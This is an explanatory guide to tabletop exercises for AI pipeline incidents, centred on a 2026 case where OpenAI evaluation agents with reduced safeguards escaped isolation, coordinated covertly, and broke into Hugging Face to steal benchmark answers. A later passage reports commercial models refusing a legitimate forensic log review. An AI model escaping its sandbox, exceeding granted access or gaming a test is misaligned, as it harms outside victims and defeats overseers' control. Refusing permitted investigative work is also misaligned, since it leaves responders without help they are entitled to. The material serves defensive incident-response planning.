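On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions and broke in to get them.

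The prototype was the main driver, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Many copies of the models were running at once as separate agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), citing an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that roughly 700 of them found a way to coordinate.

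The test was part of the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. A team planning an evaluation could usefully ask what a model will try if it can't find a legitimate answer.

OpenAI also missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, security staff opened an incident after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling that incident didn't know the agents had also set up a way to exchange messages, and OpenAI restarted the tests after repairs.

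### Why neither company's map was enough

The table shows what each company could tell from its own records on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, and on 19 July, when an alert started the investigation in which OpenAI discovered its own part in the break-in.

| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the problem begin? | Data processing | Model evaluation |
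| Who was the intruder? | An AI agent, with an unknown model and operator | OpenAI's own models |
| What did it want? | Unknown | Probably something to do with the test |
| Who else was affected? | Unknown | Unknown |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still moving through its own research systems.

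Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity linked to the ExploitGym test, but nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

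A perfect worksheet at either company would not have revealed this connection. Hugging Face could have traced the intruder only as far as the internet layer. OpenAI could have traced its models out to the internet, but it had little reason to list Hugging Face as a possible victim. Companies usually map a public model hub as a possible source of harm. Agnes's whiteboard reflects the same assumption, since none of her arrows points from Slatewell to an outsider.

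Players should therefore add outward arrows for any tool that can act on its own. They can then ask whom the tool could harm and how that person would find out whom to call.

### Outside parties to include

Several other organisations had a part in the incident, and each suggests a role for an exercise.

| Outside party | Part in the incident | Question for the players |
|---|---|---|
| The other company | Had the missing half of the records | What evidence would show that both companies are investigating the same incident? |
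| A cloud platform | Hosted a customer's unsecured program, which the agents used as a base | Who can reach that customer at the weekend? |
| Owners of outside accounts | Had exposed credentials that the agents used on four services | Who will warn them? |
| The company's AI provider | Supplied models that refused much of the investigative work | What will the team use instead? |
| The police | Received a report from Hugging Face | Does the report change if the intruder belongs to a well-known company? |

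The cloud platform was Modal. Hugging Face amended its account to make clear that the agents had used a program run by one of Modal's customers and had not compromised Modal itself (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). A supplier taking part in the exercise could correct such a mistake before the company publishes its statement.

An exercise involving two organisations works best in two rooms. One group plays the company running the evaluation, and the other plays the company that processes outsiders' datasets. Each group has its own facilitator and sees only its own company's records. Colleagues can play the second company if no real partner is available.

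The first contact between the rooms can be the customer's question of 17 July, "Has your break-in affected our data?" The players who receive it will probably add it to a pile of similar enquiries. A good objective is for the two rooms to find, within 60 minutes of that message, one piece of evidence that links their cases. They have to do this without reading credentials aloud, for example by comparing the credentials' digital fingerprints. The lawyers may also want to limit what each side admits, and working within those limits is worth practising before a real incident.

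OpenAI had taken part in CISA's 2024 exercise, which helped the agency and companies learn whom to contact about an AI incident, according to Axios. Knowing whom to contact is less useful when neither side realises that it needs the other. Other companies may well face the same problem. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed within a month that prototype agents had breached real organisations during testing.

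### Keeping up with an automated attacker

The speed of the attack is a problem for the facilitator. Agnes left at least 15 minutes between injects, and doubling or tripling the number of injects would mostly show that people can't read that fast.

An exercise works better with a manageable number of injects and more happening between them. If the players have two hours to deal with a 13-hour attack, each minute of discussion represents six and a half minutes of the attack. A ten-minute argument about who may disconnect a cluster then represents 65 minutes, during which the intruder would take nearly 350 actions at Saturday's average rate. The facilitator can mark each newly breached tool on the map while the players are still talking.

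Players who need a manager's approval for every step will fall behind. The exercise should help them find decisions a manager could approve in advance, such as disconnecting any worker that starts running unexpected code.

The facilitator also has to show many actions happening at once. Most of the intruder's attempts failed, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that these failures hid the path that worked. The facilitator could recreate this by handing the players 40 printed alerts, only four of which belong to the successful path. If the players split the pile, nobody might see all four.

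A real team would probably ask an AI model to sort them. Hugging Face did, but the Anthropic commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the job in hours, when it usually takes days. "Your AI model has refused to read the logs" is therefore a realistic inject, and the players pass if they have already tested a replacement.

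According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the intruder's messages. As with the LiteLLM attack, a team that replaced only the credentials it could easily see would have left many others in use.

The intruder's purpose, to get test answers, was also hard to guess. Players often assume that an intruder is after money or customer data and predict its next move accordingly. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever the agent sent the cloud service a destructive command, it requested only a simulation. That could look to an investigator like preparation for sabotage.

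OpenAI found that some agents declined to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. Players who saw this in their logs might reasonably conclude that two rival groups had broken in.

The facilitator should leave the intruder's purpose out of the opening and perhaps never reveal it. Halfway through, the players can write down what they think the intruder wants and which of their decisions depend on the answer. Disconnecting the worker and replacing its credentials make sense whatever the purpose, but whether to pay a ransom or announce that no customer is at risk depends on it.

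Experts disagree about how much of this is new. In SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a report on a panel discussion, Joshua Wright argues that none of the techniques was novel and that the most capable human attackers are still better. Rich Mogull, on the same panel, thinks the swarm of agents working together was new. Both views suggest the same kind of exercise scenario, in which the weaknesses are familiar and there is very little time to respond.

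The panel also warned that nobody had told these models to avoid detection, as a criminal could. A second version of the exercise might therefore use four faint alerts instead of 40 obvious ones. Rob T. Lee, another panellist, recommends running exercises with AI models that lack the usual safeguards, so that staff can see an attack at machine speed. Such an exercise would be closer to a red-team test than a discussion, and after the July intrusion it would need very careful isolation.

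Recovery can be harder too. The agents left test code that responders couldn't distinguish from real tools for hiding an intruder. SANS Institute reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. In an exercise, the senior leader could have to choose between paying for such a rebuild and spending several more days on the investigation.

### What the companies have changed

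Hugging Face says it has closed both routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It has also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. A serious alert should now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. noze adds that the company has stopped processing jobs from reaching the cloud's metadata service, the same source of temporary credentials that attackers targeted through MLflow.

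OpenAI shut down the prototype and locked away its weights. In August, it said it was building more isolated test environments and restricting their access to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

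That rule would make a good exercise objective because a note-taker can time it. It might have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the intruder took about two and a half hours to go from running code on a worker to controlling the underlying machine.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so catching the same behaviour again is an easy test. Some other changes were unfinished in August, including a tool for stopping any evaluation across the company.

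### Worksheet rows for the two companies

The owners are suggested roles. In its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance also writes that each AI agent needs a named human owner and someone authorized in advance to shut it down.

These rows describe the company running the evaluation:

| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
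|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluation, with reduced safeguards | Development stack: isolated test machines | Model evaluation | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK), used by the models against outsiders | Technical vulnerabilities, harm and abuse | The researcher who runs the test, with someone on call who can stop it |
| Research cluster | Development stack: shared machines, with credentials for other internal systems | Model training, model evaluation | Unsecured Credentials, Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The infrastructure engineer on call |

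These describe the company that processes the datasets:

| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-processing worker | Development stack: a production cluster that opens strangers' uploads, with service credentials within reach | Data processing | Exploit Public-Facing Application, Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The data engineer on call |
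| Shared cluster account | Development stack: administrator rights on several clusters | Data processing, model deployment | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The infrastructure engineer who sets its permissions |
| Source-code repositories | Internet: a hosted service, using an account that can propose and make changes | Model deployment | Valid Accounts, Supply Chain Compromise (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | The release engineer |

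## What surveys and studies show about these exercises

Most companies have never rehearsed an AI incident, according to a survey by ISACA, a professional association for IT security, auditing and governance. Studies of tabletop exercises suggest that players usually value them and often feel more confident afterwards. There is much less evidence that those players later handle real incidents better.

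### How many companies run them

ISACA's 2026 *State of Cybersecurity* survey covered more than 1,800 security professionals. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents said their organisation had never run an exercise on an AI incident, while 8% said theirs ran them regularly. Another 17% said theirs included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises, and 16% said theirs planned to start.

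These answers add up to 105%, so some respondents must have chosen more than one. People who plan to start probably also said they have never run an exercise, and some who run them regularly may do so as part of broader exercises. Depending on the size of that second overlap, between 17% and 25% of respondents work somewhere that rehearses AI incidents in some form.

The share that has rehearsed an attack on a development pipeline is probably smaller. Leaks of sensitive data through AI systems appear in 24% of AI-related exercises, AI-assisted phishing and fraud in 23%, and misuse of generative AI by staff in 21%. A company could rehearse all three without mentioning the servers that train its models.

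Some reports give 71% instead of 64%. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, presents 71% as the share of all organisations, but Hinton's breakdown shows that it comes from the survey's 494 European respondents. Mascellino's figures of 54% for helping to introduce AI systems and 60% for contributing to AI policies also match the European results; the worldwide figures are 51% and 56%. ISACA has reported Europe separately before, in a release for 2025 that used answers from 740 Europeans in a survey of more than 3,800 people. Since the 64% includes the Europeans, the figure for everyone else in 2026 should be about 61%.

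In a separate poll, ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. A fifth didn't know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The worksheet's owner column should record who is responsible.

Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's commentary on the poll. In the full results (ISACA, 2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process.

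### How far to trust the surveys

People who choose to answer surveys like these may differ from those who don't. ISACA's contacts may work for companies that take security unusually seriously, in which case exercises are even rarer elsewhere. Alternatively, people who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, which would make companies look less prepared than they are. ISACA also offers courses and credentials in AI security, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. These problems are unlikely to have reduced a majority to 8%, but they are a good reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

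The poll included auditors and privacy specialists, and an auditor may not know how to stop a model that an engineer at the same company could switch off in a minute. Because the 56% counts individual professionals who answered "don't know", the share of companies where nobody knows could be much lower.

A survey with a different sponsor had similar results. Hinton reports that Cohesity published a poll of 3,200 IT and security decision-makers in 12 countries, in which 39% said their response and recovery plans comprehensively covered attacks on AI systems, and 3% thought their plans suited threats from the most advanced AI. Cohesity sells data-recovery software, so it also benefits from such findings.

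Cost and planning time may be two reasons exercises are rare. Hays and White say an exercise run by an outside firm usually costs $30,000 to $50,000, and they cite CISA's advice to allow at least three months for planning.

### What studies have measured

An exercise might change how players feel, what they know or what they do. What they do matters most for a security team, including whether they detect an attack, how quickly they act and whether they make the right decisions. Few studies try to measure these changes in behavior, which are also the hardest of the three to measure.

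*Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers on training in IT or industrial systems, selected from 140 that were screened. Only three assessed the participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of them reported using a specific research method. In two cases, the evaluation was a discussion between the players and the organisers afterwards. The search ended in July 2023, so the review leaves out newer work.

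Four of the review's five authors later co-wrote *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026), which describes 25 exercises they ran on a web platform in their own teaching. The paper also summarises a study of short ransomware exercises by Kävrestad and colleagues.

Medical schools and hospitals use tabletop exercises too, and some of their studies measure participants' knowledge as well as their opinions. The table includes three studies: *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses* and *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*.

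| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity courses (Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) | 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates | Informal, with traditional teaching | Trainees' feedback and the views of eight instructors | More engagement and collaboration |
| Ransomware (Kävrestad and colleagues) | 90 decision-makers, in sessions of 20 to 70 minutes | None given | Opinion of the exercise | Valuable but too short |
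| Disaster medicine | 18 doctors in specialist training | Before and after | Knowledge test | 63% before, 64% after |
| The same exercise | The same doctors | Before and after | Self-rated confidence, out of 5 | 2 before, 4 after |
| Infectious disease | Nurses at small and medium-sized hospitals | Before and after | Knowledge test | Significantly higher scores |
| Influenza | Staff of shared living settings, half of them new to influenza outbreaks | Before and after | Self-rated readiness | Significant increase |

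The doctors' confidence doubled while their test scores barely changed, which shows why confidence is a poor substitute for performance. Everyone who answered the second survey called the exercise an effective teaching tool. But the study is too small to rule out a modest gain in knowledge, since 22 people completed the first survey and only 13 completed the second.

The nurses learned something, so tabletop exercises can teach facts. The influenza study did not evaluate changes in practice, so it does not show whether the exercises also change behaviour.

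None of the studies in the table measured detection, response speed or correct decisions in a later incident, and none involved a machine-learning pipeline. The main reason to run these exercises on pipelines is therefore that they find gaps. A company that discovers that a package index has no owner or that a log is missing has learned something useful, whether or not its staff have become better at responding to incidents.

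Hays and White propose a preparedness score, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. A manager rates each team from 1 to 10 on skills, knowledge, resources, cohesion, adaptability and experience, then divides the total by 60. Their example uses made-up ratings to illustrate the calculation, with one team scoring 50 out of 60, or 0.83, and another scoring 28, or 0.47. The score also measures what a team has before an incident, such as certificates and years of service, rather than how it performs during one.

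Better evidence would be hard to get because companies that run exercises probably spend more on security in general, so comparing them with companies that don't would make the exercises look more effective than they are. A large company could run a fairer test by choosing half of its pipeline teams at random to play an exercise. A month later, it could trigger the same harmless alarm in every pipeline, such as someone using a decoy password, and record how long each team took to notice and whom it called. Even 20 teams would be a small sample, but the result would be better evidence of performance than another questionnaire.

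### Checking what players claim

A discussion can't show whether a backup or an alert works. The note-taker can mark every claim that affected the outcome so that someone can check those claims on a real system or a copy of one.

| Claim during the exercise | Check afterwards |
|---|---|
| "We would go back to last week's model" | Restore it on a spare machine and compare its digital fingerprint with the one on record |
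| "We would notice someone copying a model out" | Send a dummy file of the same size to an approved outside account and see who gets an alert |
| "We would cancel that credential" | Cancel a test credential, then try to use it |
| "We could switch the model off in ten minutes" | Time it during planned maintenance |
| "We know which models used that dataset" | Pick an old dataset, give the team an hour, and compare its list with the training records |

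The fourth check would measure whether the respondents who believed they could halt an AI system within an hour can do so. These tests need the system owner's permission, and some have to be run at a quiet time of day, but most would take an engineer less than an afternoon.

Emulation goes further by having a team copy an attacker's known steps on a system it has permission to attack, then check which steps the defences stopped. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's Secure AI project has produced guidance and playbook structures for emulating threats to AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against a company's chatbot, with code that lets a team choose which model to test. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for automating such tests.

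A company learns little about its development pipeline from a chatbot scenario. It would have to write its own test to find out whether the experiment tracker's account can overwrite a production model. It can use ordinary security-testing tools for much of that work, because a stolen password works the same way on a training server as anywhere else.

### Scenarios that repeat old attacks

Taking scenarios from published incidents has a drawback, because the players practise for an attack that has already happened. Before July 2026, for example, few facilitators would have invented a scenario in which an intruder breaks into a company to cheat on a test. One paper in Vykopal and colleagues' 2024 review describes software that collects articles about past incidents and generates new scenarios from them.

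Another paper in the review proposes that players bring their own unsolved problems and work out during the session what each problem really is. In most exercises, the designer has already defined the problem. For a pipeline exercise, the facilitator could ask each player beforehand to describe one failure they wouldn't know how to handle. A data engineer might worry that a supplier will go bankrupt and the only record of how it labelled the data will be lost.

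Vykopal and colleagues found in their 2026 study that designers who relied on intuition tended to choose topics that interested them, and missed the gaps in their trainees' knowledge. Asking the players also helps with this problem.

A team's first exercise can still follow a real case closely, and later ones can change one element. For example, the facilitator could keep the LiteLLM attack's credential theft but hide the malicious code in a photo-labelling tool, which has a different owner and runs on different machines.

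### Maps that go out of date

A worksheet starts to go out of date as soon as someone installs a tool or widens an account's permissions. Attacker techniques change too, and Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Few companies will want to revise every row each month. A more practical approach is to date each row and have its owner confirm it every quarter and whenever the tool moves or its account changes. The team can check the techniques shortly before an exercise.

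The owners can only confirm the tools they know about, so someone should also compare the worksheet with a record that doesn't depend on memory, such as the cloud provider's list of running machines and active accounts. A server on that list but missing from the worksheet, like the second MLflow server in the August scenario, needs a row and an owner.

Hays and White suggest another way to keep up, a weekly "micro-tabletop" in which one engineer works through a short scenario about their own system with a language model as the facilitator. This takes little time and would probably catch changes to a single tool, but it is a poor replacement for a full session because the difficult questions in a pipeline are often about who depends on whom. Vykopal and colleagues (2026) also warn that a discussion exercise loses its value without a facilitator to bring out disagreements and slow down a hasty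 consensus. The Slatewell players had a facilitator, but they still spent half an hour blaming the labels and needed a spare inject to change their minds.

One study in the 2024 review sorts human facilitators' mistakes into errors of commission, where the facilitator does something that misleads the group, and errors of omission, where the facilitator fails to do something the group needed. A colleague watching the facilitator could note both kinds for the debrief.

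### What experts want companies to do

For *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. The paper ranks the options separately for importance and cost-effectiveness. Playbooks for responding to AI incidents rank third for cost-effectiveness, just behind specifications for top-tier red-teaming. Neither is in the top ten for importance, so these experts seem to regard playbooks as a cost-effective improvement but not the field's most pressing need. Sharing information about incidents ranks second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

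Threat models of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. OpenAI's models carried out much the same kind of attack that month before they reached Hugging Face.

The rankings are expert opinion, and three of the paper's authors have a financial interest because they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming. They disclose that the red-teaming recommendation could bring Irregular business. RAND, the research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias. Playbooks are not among the recommendations disclosed as potentially benefiting Irregular, so the playbook ranking is a little easier to trust.

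The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has published a more detailed guide called the *AI Incident Response Framework*. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026) summarises the guide under the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. The last column of the table adds a question a facilitator could ask about a pipeline.

| Function | What companies should do | Question for a pipeline exercise |
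|---|---|---|
| Govern | Write response policies for AI incidents, and state suppliers' duties in their contracts | Does our labelling vendor have to tell us about a break-in? |
| Identify | List models, connections and data sources | Which tool is missing from the worksheet? |
| Protect | Keep logs, limit what models can do, and check training data | Who would spot false labels before training starts? |
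| Detect | Watch prompts, outputs and system behaviour, and compare logs from different sources | Who can read both the firewall's logs and the training records? |
| Respond | Bring machine-learning, infrastructure, legal and security staff together | Which of them can we reach on a Sunday? |
| Recover | Go back to an earlier model, and retrain if the attack involved the training data | Which version do we trust, and why? |

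Much of the guide concerns applications built on language models, so a company that trains its own models will need to add to it. The "Identify" step, for instance, covers model endpoints and data sources, but Hengesbaugh's summary doesn't mention build runners or security scanners.

Hengesbaugh, a lawyer, advises companies to add an AI procedure to their existing incident plan and keep the same leaders, rather than write a separate playbook, because an AI incident often also involves privacy or an ordinary break-in. By that reasoning, the 17% of ISACA's respondents who include AI in broader exercises may be taking the right approach. The AI part could shrink to one inject near the end of the exercise, but a company could avoid this by giving it its own objective.

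He also asks how a company would save evidence that soon disappears, such as prompts, an agent's memory and the record of which tools it used. A facilitator could turn this into a good inject by telling players that it is 11.20 p.m. and the agent's activity log deletes itself at midnight.

### Counting the fixes that work

A company can estimate whether its exercises help, without waiting for a real attack, by tracking the share of follow-up actions that staff have closed and a technical test has confirmed.

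Six of Slatewell's seven actions are due by the end of February 2027. Suppose that on 1 March the company has marked all six as closed. Two are changes on paper that make Moira responsible for outside packages and give Paulo the authority to take the inference server offline. A technical test can check the other four. Three pass, but the fourth fails because the registry still accepts an unsigned file from the build runner. Slatewell has closed 100% of the actions due and confirmed 75% of the ones it can test. The failed test is the most useful result because without it everyone would believe the registry was safe.

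After a team revises its written plan, someone could phone the on-call engineer one evening and ask who can take the inference server offline. If the engineer doesn't know, the new plan hasn't reached the people who need it.

A team can improve its percentage by choosing trivial actions or dropping hard ones. To prevent this, the company should count every action agreed on the day of the exercise, including any it later abandons, and report the most serious ones separately. It should also repeat the tests after a few months, because a software update or a hurried release can undo a fix.

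The percentage measures repairs to the pipeline, not whether the players are improving. To measure that, the facilitator can time the same task in each exercise, such as listing every tool that installed a given library, with a different library each time. One paper in the 2024 review suggests scoring responses for accuracy and completeness as well as timeliness. A complete list that takes twenty minutes is better than one that takes five but omits the notebook server.
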